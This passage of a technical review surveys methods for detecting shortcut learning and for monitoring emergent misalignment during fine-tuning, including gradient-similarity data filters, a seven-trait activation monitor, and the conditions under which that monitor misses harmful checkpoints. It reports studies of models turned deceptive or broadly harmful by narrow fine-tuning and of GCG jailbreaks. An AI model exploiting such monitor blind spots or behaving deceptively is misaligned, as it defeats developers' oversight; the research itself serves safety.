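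### Finding hidden groups by clustering and by loss

The developer in this example already suspects the background, but other methods look for groups that nobody has labelled. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) mentions a well-known model for reading chest X-rays that was much worse at recognizing a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain. Drains are a common treatment, so a diagnosis mattered most for the patients without one.

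The GEORGE method trains a network normally, compresses its activations with UMAP and clusters the images within each class. Standard clustering methods often missed small groups, so GEORGE looks for extra clusters and then discards the spurious ones. It then uses the clusters as groups to train a second network with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss on the group where it is highest.

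Sohoni and colleagues also explain why hidden groups should be visible in the activations. If two groups within a class had the same distribution of activations, the rest of the network would be equally accurate on both. A large difference in accuracy therefore implies that the groups' activations are at least partly separable. This supports the premise that harmful changes alter the similarities between examples, but only if the probe set contains enough images from the group with lower accuracy to form a cluster.

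Across four image tasks, GEORGE reduced the error rate on the worst group by 22% on average, compared with 51% for group DRO using the true groups. Accuracy on GEORGE's worst cluster was also a better estimate of the true worst-group accuracy than overall accuracy was, with a gap less than half as large on average.

Training loss offers a simpler way to find the same images. After one epoch of standard training, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified 86.2% of the training images correctly, but only 7.1% of those in the worst group. By the end of full training, it classified every group correctly. Training losses therefore reveal this shortcut only early in the run, before the network has memorized the exceptions.

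*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a network briefly, lists the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second network that gives those images more weight. The list also includes images that are difficult for reasons other than the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues' network made about 660 errors after one epoch. Even if it had misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land, they would have made up less than a tenth of those errors.

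Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023) combine the two ideas in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. Their method, SPARE, clusters the network's early outputs within each class, then samples images from small clusters more often. They argue that if the misleading feature is simple and not too noisy, it largely determines the outputs early in training, so images that break the pattern get different outputs from the rest of their class.

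The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, as reported in its own paper:

| Method | How it finds the groups | Group labels it needs | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | It does not look for groups | None | 60.0% |
| GEORGE | Clusters of activations | None | 76.2% |
| Just Train Twice | Early errors | Validation images, for tuning | 86.7% |
| SPARE | Clusters of early outputs | Validation images, for tuning | About 90% |
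| Group DRO, stopped early | The true groups | Every training image | 86.0% |

These figures are not directly comparable, because even the results of standard training vary between papers. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 70.65% for standard training on Waterbirds. In the same paper, on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy at recognizing blond hair from 44.89% to 79.71% but lowered average accuracy from 95.33% to 87.78%.

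The high score for SPARE is also weak evidence that comparing examples works better than using the loss. Waterbirds has only two classes, so the network's output for an image is determined by one number, the probability it gives the correct label. The loss is −log of that probability, so dividing a class into two clusters by this number is the same as setting a threshold on the loss. The two approaches can differ more when there are many classes, because images with the same loss may have different wrong answers.

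*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. PDE, an existing method, had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's method on the original data, but its accuracy dropped by about 34.7% on the altered mix. Similarly, a probe set whose waterbirds on land were all ducks could miss failures on other species. The paper also reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. Even a few label errors matter for waterbirds on land, because the group has only 56 training images and each is nearly 2% of it.

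Developers may not need to identify a shortcut exactly. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment without the label for gender, the misleading feature. They instead used a label for lipstick, along with four irrelevant features such as glasses. Group DRO still reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training. A probe set sorted by a rough guess at the shortcut may also be enough to reveal a problem.

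### Strong features that the model may not use

The main objection to using similarity matrices to detect shortcut learning is that they show how strongly a model represents a feature, which may differ from how much the feature affects its answers. At the early checkpoint in the invented run, the similarity matrix matches the background almost perfectly. But if the next layer multiplies the first neuron's activation by 2 and the second's by 0, the output depends only on the bird, and the model is right on every background.

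Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, using artificial images whose shape, colour and texture they controlled. When two features predicted the label equally well, networks mainly represented the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network. Networks trained to recognize both an easy and a hard feature had activations most similar to those of networks trained on the easy one alone. A developer using representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare these networks could easily have missed that the ones trained on both features had also learned the hard one.

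In *Learned Feature Representations are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to report several features of each input. The networks learned all of them equally well, but features that were simpler or learned earlier accounted for more of the variation in the activations. The task required every feature equally, so these differences did not reflect how much the networks used each one. This is a particular problem for detecting shortcuts, which are often simple and learned early. A shortcut may continue to dominate the similarity matrix after the model has learned to rely on something better.

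Activations that group examples by the intended feature can also hide a network's reliance on a shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took networks that had learned Waterbirds through standard training and retrained only the last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose to about 93%, so the activations must already have contained good information about the bird that the original last layer used poorly. A developer who saw clear grouping by bird in those activations might have wrongly concluded that the network was safe to use on unusual backgrounds.

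### Matching distance tables

Two systems can also have similar distance tables while relying on different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to Inferring Mechanistic Similarity Using Representational Similarity Analysis*. In one experiment, they trained one network on ordinary images and another on images with a small artificial mark whose position revealed the class. They placed the marks far apart for classes that were far apart in the first network's activations. The second network relied on the marks, yet its distance table closely resembled the first network's. The resemblance was much weaker when the marks were arranged differently.

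A probe set of only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water would have a simpler version of this problem, as does the earlier pair of a cow on grass and a camel on sand. The problem is harder to spot in Dujmović and colleagues' example because the mark is inconspicuous and the match extends to the finer distances between classes.

### Causal tests, paired images and gradients

The most direct way to address both problems is to change one feature and see whether the model's answer changes. With Waterbirds, a developer can paste the same bird onto land and water backgrounds. If the predicted label changes, the background must have affected it. The developer can also alter the model's activations, for example by removing the direction that separates the two backgrounds, and check whether the answers change.

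Paired images also improve the similarity matrix. Because the two images in a pair differ only in the background, they remove the accidental match between bird and background that produces a mimic effect. Even with paired images, however, the matrix does not show whether the network uses the background. In the early checkpoint example, the two images in a pair have very different activations but exactly the same output, so the developer has to check the output too.

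Gradient kernels should help because they depend on how the output responds to the weights. Whether they do depends on which weights the developer includes. In the same example, let b be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let g be 1 for water and −1 for land. The output is

f = w₁pb + w₂qg

with p = 0.5, q = 2, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. If all four of these numbers are trainable weights, the gradient kernel for two images has the following parts:

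| Weights included | Kernel | CKA with bird table | CKA with background table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, w₁ and w₂ | 0.25bb′ + 4gg′ | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Earlier layer, p and q | 4bb′ | 1.00 | 0 |
| All four | 4.25bb′ + 4gg′ | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The last layer's kernel is the similarity matrix of the activations, so it has the same flaw. The earlier layer's kernel correctly leaves out the background, because changing q has no effect while w₂ is 0. Real networks reuse many weights across features, so the separation would be less clean. A loss kernel may also include some background, because w₂ is slightly nonzero in some of the sampled weight settings, which connects the background to the output.

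Given these replies, the similarity matrix has a smaller role, but it can still help a developer choose which of many candidate features to test. A causal test can then establish whether the model relies on that feature. Neither method can show whether relying on it is a mistake, because that depends on what the developer wants the model to do, as it does with a backdoor's trigger.

### ReSi's shortcut test

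The ReSi benchmark includes a test of whether similarity measures can distinguish networks that rely on a shortcut to different degrees. For images, Klabunde and colleagues assigned each class a colour and added a small coloured dot at a random position in each image. They trained some networks on images where the dot's colour always matched the class, some where it matched in 75% of images, and some where the colour carried no information about the class. For text, they added a special token that revealed the label with varying reliability.

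They then compared the networks' activations on test examples with random shortcuts. These examples resemble a balanced probe set because the dot no longer predicts the class. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve for identifying pairs of networks trained with equally reliable shortcuts. It is 1 if every such pair ranks above all other pairs. With five networks at each of three reliability levels, 30 of the 105 pairs match, so random ranking would score about 0.29.

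| Network and task | CKA | RSA | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ViT-L/32 (a large vision transformer), photographs | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| BERT, pairs of sentences | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| SmolLM2, film reviews | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SmolLM2, pairs of sentences | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

All three measures scored 1.00 on six of the seven networks trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They did much worse on BERT, where CKA was not far above chance for film reviews. They did better on SmolLM2, a larger and newer model, so the weakness may be specific to older models or to how Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned them. Averaging BERT's activations over all tokens lowered CKA's score on film reviews further, to 0.27.

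Good scores on this test do not show that similarity detects shortcuts better than loss does. Klabunde and colleagues kept only groups of networks that clearly differed in accuracy on examples with random shortcuts. A developer with the same labelled examples could therefore use accuracy to tell which networks relied more on the shortcut, without the similarity matrix. The test also compares finished networks trained on different data, not checkpoints of a single run.

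### Geometric markers of failure

Building a balanced probe set requires some idea of what might go wrong. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict failure on new data using only familiar data. They treated the activations for each class of images as a cloud of points and measured three properties. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud varies, with more weight on points that matter for separating the classes. The effective radius R is the cloud's spread relative to the distance of its centre. The effective utility Ψ ranges from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed the cloud inefficiently.

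Together these determine how many random combinations of neurons are needed to keep P classes separable at least half the time:

N = PD / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

For two classes with R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, lowering D from 10 to 5 reduces N from 11.1 to 5.6. A lower dimension therefore makes the familiar classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suspected that it also means the network has kept fewer features that might be useful elsewhere. These measures are relational in that they can be computed from the dot products between examples.

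In work presented as a poster, Chou and colleagues trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate and other settings. All of them reached training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. The researchers then froze each network and trained a new last layer to recognize the classes in CIFAR-100. Across five designs, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 for the new classes and from 0.12 to 0.76 for the original ones. Measuring the geometry on the training images gave similarly strong results, so a monitor might not need separate data.

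The second test used pretrained networks from the PyTorch software library, which offers two sets of weights for each of 20 designs. Version 2 is always more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues predicted that the version with higher dimension and utility would do better on nine other image collections, and were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. They report that choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. Their published results also show that always choosing version 1 would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67%. The geometric markers did only slightly better than that rule, and they were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons for the two largest vision transformers.

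The link to shortcuts is also indirect. In these experiments, the new data had new classes, whereas Waterbirds keeps the same two classes and changes only the backgrounds. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes the same and damaged the images with noise or blur, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. They suggest that low dimension and utility reflect reliance on a small set of features, but in the poster they leave a rigorous connection to shortcut learning for future work.

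A falling dimension would also be a poor warning sign on its own. Untrained networks have a very high dimension and generalize badly, so some fall is part of learning. Chou and colleagues therefore compare only networks that are about equally accurate on familiar data. A developer would need reference runs that had reached the same accuracy to make the same comparison during a run.

### Relational signals against loss and weights

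Relational signals have been most useful where loss on suitable examples was unavailable. GEORGE improved on standard training without group labels, and the geometric markers predicted performance on new classes better than accuracy did. Sohoni, Sagawa and their colleagues report no Waterbirds result showing that similarities between examples can reveal a shortcut earlier than per-example losses from the same run.

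A fair test would compare how early loss and the relational signal each identify the waterbirds on land, using the same unlabelled groups and checkpoints for both. The test should continue after the network has memorized its training images. By then the waterbirds on land have low loss, but their activations may still form a separate cluster, so the relational signal has its best chance of outperforming loss at this stage.

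There is even less evidence on weights. Chou and colleagues compute all their markers from outputs or activations. They cite their own earlier work, which found their geometric measures more discriminating than the size of weight changes, but that was for studying how networks learn features, not for detecting whether a network has learned a shortcut. There appears to be no direct comparison on Waterbirds. Such a comparison should probably examine the last layer separately, because Kirichenko and colleagues removed most of the network's dependence on the background by retraining only that layer.

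## Detecting shifts in values during fine-tuning

A shift in values gives a monitor less to look for than a backdoor or a shortcut does, because no trigger or background marks the affected inputs and the model may go wrong on subjects that its training data never mentions. Most of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly much more widely. Researchers comparing gradients have found some connection between the narrow training examples and the broad harm. But the most thoroughly tested monitor tracks the model's average activation and doesn't compare examples.

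### The insecure-code experiment

Besides training GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security holes, Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the requests gave a legitimate reason for them, such as testing a security scanner. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment. The requests must matter too, because they determine whether the same answer is helpful or deceptive.

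A relational account fits these results. The model may come to treat insecure code for an unsuspecting user and harmful advice on other subjects as examples of the same thing. In the gradient kernel, a positive entry for two examples means training on one also makes the model's answer to the other more likely. Suppose each training step on insecure code lowers the loss on some harmful answer by 0.01. After 300 steps that loss has fallen by 3, and because the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, the answer is about 20 times as likely as before. If the entry for the harmful answer and code with a legitimate purpose were zero, 300 steps on that code would not change the answer's probability. A connection too weak to notice in one pair of examples could have a large effect when thousands of training examples share it.

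A developer could predict the harm before training if the connection already exists in the starting model, or monitor the connection as it forms if fine-tuning creates it.

### Signs of a shared mechanism

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared examples of insecure code with and without a stated educational purpose in the starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model. For each example, Giordani computed the loss on each token of the answer and the gradient for one set of weights in the last attention layer. Measured by cosine similarity, examples from the same dataset resembled each other, while examples from different datasets were often at right angles or pointed in opposite directions, even though the answers were the same. The model therefore distinguished the two kinds of request before any fine-tuning on them.

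Some of the opposition may come from the method, because Giordani subtracted an average before computing the cosines. If that average covered both datasets, subtracting it would push their gradients apart even if they were similar. For instance, the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but subtracting their average, (3, 0), changes the cosine to −1. The tables also contained only code, so they don't show whether insecure code resembles harmful advice.

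Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code, and recorded how far and in what direction the activations moved for each training prompt and for unrelated test prompts. They then tried to reconstruct the movement of each test prompt from the average movement of the training prompts and the 128 main directions in which their movements varied. At the last token of the prompt, the cosine between the reconstructed and actual movements was about 0.7 to 0.9.

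Test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning moved more like them afterwards. In a middle layer, this overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in how well the reconstruction worked, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. This is good evidence that relations in the starting model affect how training generalizes. But a similarity matrix might still change little during the run, because the reconstruction included a movement common to all the prompts, which centering would remove.

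Causal evidence also suggests that different kinds of narrow training affect the same parts of a model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked the attention heads by how much each one moved the activations in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model reduced the share of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports model. They tested this on only nine prompts, but replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect.

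Giordani attributes these changes to the erosion of earlier safety training, which lets the pretrained model's behaviour return. The pretrained and misaligned models both gave a high probability to a harmful answer that the safety-trained model suppressed. If this is right, a developer could compare each checkpoint's similarity matrix with the pretrained model's and treat growing agreement as a warning. However, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models usually differed from the pretrained model in how harmful their answers were. Across individual questions, the two models' harmfulness scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3, so any return to the earlier behaviour is partial.

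### Gradients before and after fine-tuning

*Follow the Gradient* tests the relational account more directly, because it compares insecure code with the harmful answers themselves. Its method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses the gradient that each example produces. The gradient for a layer's weights is a matrix. Random projections on both sides shrink it to 32 by 32, and the method then approximates this smaller matrix by the product of two lists of 32 numbers, u and v. It therefore stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The similarity of two examples is

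s(z, z′) = Σ (u · u′)(v · v′)

where the sum runs over the layers. This equals the dot product of the two compressed gradients, so the score is an inexpensive relative of TracIn. SimpleLoRIF also computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, which saves about 92% of the time. At this setting, the researchers processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors.

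They applied the method to two models fine-tuned on insecure code: the Qwen model that Betley and colleagues released, and a reproduction with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They put non-coding questions to each model and kept the clearly misaligned answers. Each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples then received a score, its average gradient similarity to those answers. The table gives the AUROC of this score for telling insecure examples from secure ones:

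| Model that supplies the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

Before fine-tuning, all four values were fairly close to chance, so a developer could not have predicted the harm from these gradients. Afterwards the connection was clear in Mistral and weak in Qwen. This suggests that fine-tuning creates the connection, at least in the last four blocks.

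The Mistral result may look stronger than it is, because the fine-tuned model had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. Training changes an example's gradient, partly by lowering its loss, so the score might reflect which examples the model had seen. The control, which used the model before fine-tuning, can't rule this out. Repeating the test on a model trained on the secure code would help, because any effect of familiarity would then favour the secure examples.

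A training run that has not yet gone wrong has not produced harmful answers, so a monitor has to use ones from another source. When the researchers gave the fine-tuned Qwen model harmful answers from Mistral, insecure code scored below secure code about three times out of four (the value of 0.247). An alarm triggered by rising similarity could have missed the problem. The researchers also measured similarity only at the start and end of training, so nobody knows whether it rises before the behaviour changes.

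### Predicting which data will weaken safety

Gradient and activation similarity have a longer record as filters for fine-tuning data. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched for ordinary-looking examples that make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. They used two collections of instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly, and removed openly harmful material. They then selected the 100 examples most similar to ten harmful ones and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on them. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the resulting models answered:

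| Fine-tuning data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole collection | 34.6% | 44.8% |

By comparison, 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions, which a filter for harmful content would probably not remove.

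The gradient method worked only when it contrasted harmful answers with safe ones. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly examples by their similarity to harmful answers alone, the top 100 gave 4.9% and the bottom 100 gave 47.9%, the reverse of what they expected. After they subtracted each example's similarity to safe answers to the same harmful requests, the top 100 gave 53.3% and the bottom 100 gave 17.5%. Similarity to a harmful answer can come from its subject or format, and the subtraction removes much of what harmful and safe answers share. A training monitor would probably need the same kind of paired examples.

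Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, asked whether safety training is more fragile when its examples resemble the later fine-tuning data. They trained versions of Llama 2 on different selections of safety examples and then fine-tuned each version on Alpaca. After fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers was 44.7% for the version trained on 5,000 safety examples chosen for high similarity to Alpaca, compared with 39.7% for 5,000 chosen for low similarity. The gap grew to 10.3 percentage points when the researchers also mixed some safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

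But the effect was inconsistent. With 1,000 safety examples, a random selection scored 56.3%, worse than the high-similarity selection's 48.3%. When the fine-tuning data was openly harmful, the low-similarity version with 5,000 examples did slightly worse than the high-similarity one. Using all 7,700 or so safety examples gave 32.3% on Alpaca, better than either selection of 5,000, so similarity may matter less than the amount of safety data. Hsiung and colleagues measured similarity before fine-tuning. This could help a developer decide which runs to watch closely, but it can't show when a run goes wrong.

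*Follow the Gradient* extended this kind of filtering to Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. The researchers scored every example by its gradient similarity to unsafe answers and removed the top 20%, leaving a dataset they call SafeTulu. They then fine-tuned three small models and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% with all the data to 37% with SafeTulu for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama, and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. With a filter that used another language model to judge each example's text, the rates were 47.3% for Qwen, 39% for Llama and 46% for Olmo. Scores on tests of general ability mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

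The similarities for SafeTulu came from a small Qwen model before any of this fine-tuning. A starting model's gradients can therefore help predict a general loss of safety, although they did not predict emergent misalignment. But the filter also removed some plain refusals of harmful requests, which suggests that the score partly reflects a request's subject. Removing 40% of the data instead of 20% raised Llama's attack rate to 39%, slightly above the rate without filtering.

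### A monitor based on seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor specifically for emergent misalignment during training. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions telling the model to show it and five telling it to do the opposite. They combined each instruction with 30 questions and recorded the activations at the last token of the input. This gave 150 lists of activations for the trait and 150 for its opposite. The difference between the averages of these two sets, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction d. They computed the seven directions from the original model and kept them fixed during training.

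Every ten training steps, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts and averages their activations at the same position. If this average is h₀ in the original model and hₖ at checkpoint k, the movement along a trait's direction is

Δs = (hₖ − h₀) · d

The monitor divides each of the seven movements by the length of h₀, because activation sizes differ greatly between models. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates what share of the checkpoint's answers would be misaligned. The monitor raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds 6%.

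To get labelled examples for the random forest, Nghiem and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, with three seeds each, and measured the behaviour of all 624 checkpoints. They then tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from runs on three new datasets. The error rates quoted earlier, 1.8% for missed harmful checkpoints and 2.0% for false alarms, come from this test.

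These results depended on the statistical method. With gradient boosting, which also combines decision trees, the monitor missed 2.3% but raised false alarms on 11.6% of harmless checkpoints. With a simple linear method, it missed 16.6% and raised false alarms on 21.1%. The random forest did best of the three on the test data, so its error rates may be somewhat higher on a new set of runs.

The simpler signals compared earlier missed far more, from 17.1% for the layer-by-layer size of the weight change to 50.2% for its total size. The researchers also tried other ways to summarize the movement of the average activation:

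| Summary of the movement | Missed harmful checkpoints | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The main axis of movement within those seven | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| The seven main directions found from the data | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| 256 features learned from the original model | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The choice of traits also mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. Measuring only the distance moved along the main axis lost useful detail. Two Llama checkpoints had moved equally far along it, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

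The monitor also did well on the matched runs described earlier, in which models learned either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Models trained on the dangerous answers gave misaligned responses 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for those trained on the harmless answers. The monitor missed 6.2% of the harmful checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the others, even though harmless training also changed the activations a lot.

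The monitor doesn't measure relations between examples, because it first averages over the 115 prompts and so discards the differences between them that a centered similarity matrix keeps. The two signals could complement each other. For example, if training moved half of the prompts towards harmfulness and the other half away from it by the same amount, the average would not change but the matrix would.

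### When the monitor gives an alarm and where it fails

The monitor is better at replacing behavioural tests than at giving early warning. In 16 of the 24 runs that became harmful, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold. It was early in four runs and late in the other four. It can still save work when used to decide when to run those tests, since it needs only the activations for 115 prompts.

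It becomes much less reliable when the run differs from the ones used to calibrate it:

| Change in conditions | Missed harmful checkpoints |
|---|---|
| All weights trained, instead of an adapter | About 22% |
| Qwen 14B, with a random forest from the smaller models | 100% |
| Qwen 14B, after calibration on its own runs | 16.4% |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC above 0.92, but its threshold was a problem. Activations made almost all of their movement within ten steps, whereas with adapters the movement built up over about 60. The monitor also failed on runs that started from an already misaligned model, and new calibration data did not restore a good balance between misses and false alarms.

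Calibration must include enough harmful runs. Without the three datasets of harmful advice, the monitor missed 7.6%. Also removing the extreme sports data, the only remaining dataset that had made all the models misaligned, raised this to 68.0%. A developer therefore has to create some misaligned models on purpose, and the monitor may not recognize kinds of harm that those models don't show.

Adapter weights might support a similar monitor. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes Fierro and Roger's method for detecting emergent misalignment from the cosine between a fine-tuning update and a "misalignment direction" in the weights. The evidence so far comes from models of up to 7 billion parameters. This method and the trait monitor both measure movement along a chosen direction, so comparing them would be fairer than comparing seven trait scores with the total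 size of the weight change.

### What training loss can show

Monitoring training loss missed 47.0% of the harmful checkpoints in tests by Nghiem and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues found a much closer link between loss and misalignment. They fine-tuned one Qwen model on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules. Runs with a lower final loss on the training data gave more harmful answers, and the correlation with the logarithm of the loss reached 0.86 on one set of 320 questions. No schedule gave a much safer model than another at the same or lower loss, and the largest such differences on sets of 200 or more questions were about 2 to 5 points on a 100-point scale.

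Zhang and colleagues compared runs on the same harmful data, where a lower loss means the model has learned more of it. Nghiem and colleagues needed to recognize harm across different datasets, some harmless, and loss also falls when a model learns harmless material such as mathematics. They also used the loss logged at a single training step, which is noisier than a separate measurement after training. Loss is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned from harmful data, if the developer already knows the data is harmful.

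### Doubts about what the monitors should detect

Schreiber and Goldstein question how common emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure and secure code. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentences, and counted misalignment only if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure one. Misalignment appeared with both random seeds in only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and with one seed in three others. They did reproduce the effect in GPT-4o. They point out that the well-known rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

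These results don't mean that small models are safe. Schreiber and Goldstein's main experiment used insecure code, while Nghiem and colleagues used harmful advice and got strong effects in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The evidence on size also conflicts. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship across eight models, the most susceptible of which had 14 billion parameters. If harmful runs are rare, however, a larger share of a monitor's alarms will be false.

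Misalignment also tended to appear late. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein observed it, a developer could have stopped training before it became statistically significant and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the coding task. In one DeepSeek run, the last safe checkpoint was at step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93.3% of the task. A harmful change can therefore occur after progress on the main task has almost stopped, so monitoring should continue after the loss levels off. But "safe" here means only that 720 completions showed no significant difference, and smaller changes could have begun earlier.

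In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested a weight-space signal that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At each step they compared the adapter's weights with those from five steps before and five steps after. If the weights move in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. If the weights reverse direction, the cosine is 1. The signal jumped at about step 200 in the first phase, but the jump did not match the change in behaviour or recur in later phases.

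This is a useful warning against treating any sudden internal change as a sign of harm. The evidence is limited to one model and mainly one dataset. The comparison may also mix two set-ups, because the jump comes from a run with the smallest possible adapter, but the paper compares it with behaviour scores labelled as coming from a larger one.

Rao and colleagues also found a flaw in their data. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and training it on more risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After matching the lengths, they could make the model misaligned a second time. This is another reason to match the lengths of harmful and harmless examples in a probe set.

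Even a reliable misalignment rate can hide important differences. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. If a behaviour's rate rises from r to r′, its score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so an increase from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5, because it uses up half of the remaining room. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models, and compared these scores with the rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions.

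The single rate was a good guide to the average change, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of zero on the eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Fine-tuning on one set of wrong mathematics answers also gave a rate of zero but raised the deception score by 0.31. Each combination was run with only one seed, so some of these differences may be specific to a run.

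The trait monitor learned to predict a single rate, so a run that made a model deceptive without changing its answers to those questions would have counted as harmless in both calibration and testing. Nghiem and colleagues reduced this concern somewhat with two checks, though neither replaces separate scores for each behaviour. They checked their monitor against a separate set of 140 prompts covering the seven traits, and the two classifications agreed 96.4% of the time. A second AI judge also put each of the 36 test runs in the same category as the first judge had.

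Separate scores can also show the order in which problems appear. *Emergent Misalignment* evaluated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at every checkpoint and found that, during training on medical data, false statements increased 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers did. During training on mathematics, false statements increased but malicious answers did not. An alarm based on false statements would therefore have given useful warning of malice during the medical training but a false one during the mathematics training.

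### Similarity matrices and value shifts

No published study appears to use RSA, CKA or a loss kernel to detect emergent misalignment during training. The study of virtue and vice described at the start logged an RSA score, but the score measured how closely a model's similarities matched human judgements, and the study did not test how often an alarm would be right. The CKA comparison of guard models used only the models from before and after fine-tuning.

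Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, seems to have the same gap. Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and leave open whether their signal appears under reinforcement learning. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses susceptibilities to reduce biases in reward models, which supply the rewards. It computes a susceptibility for each comparison between a preferred and a rejected answer. This could help a developer find a bad incentive, but it does not measure how values change in the model trained on those rewards.

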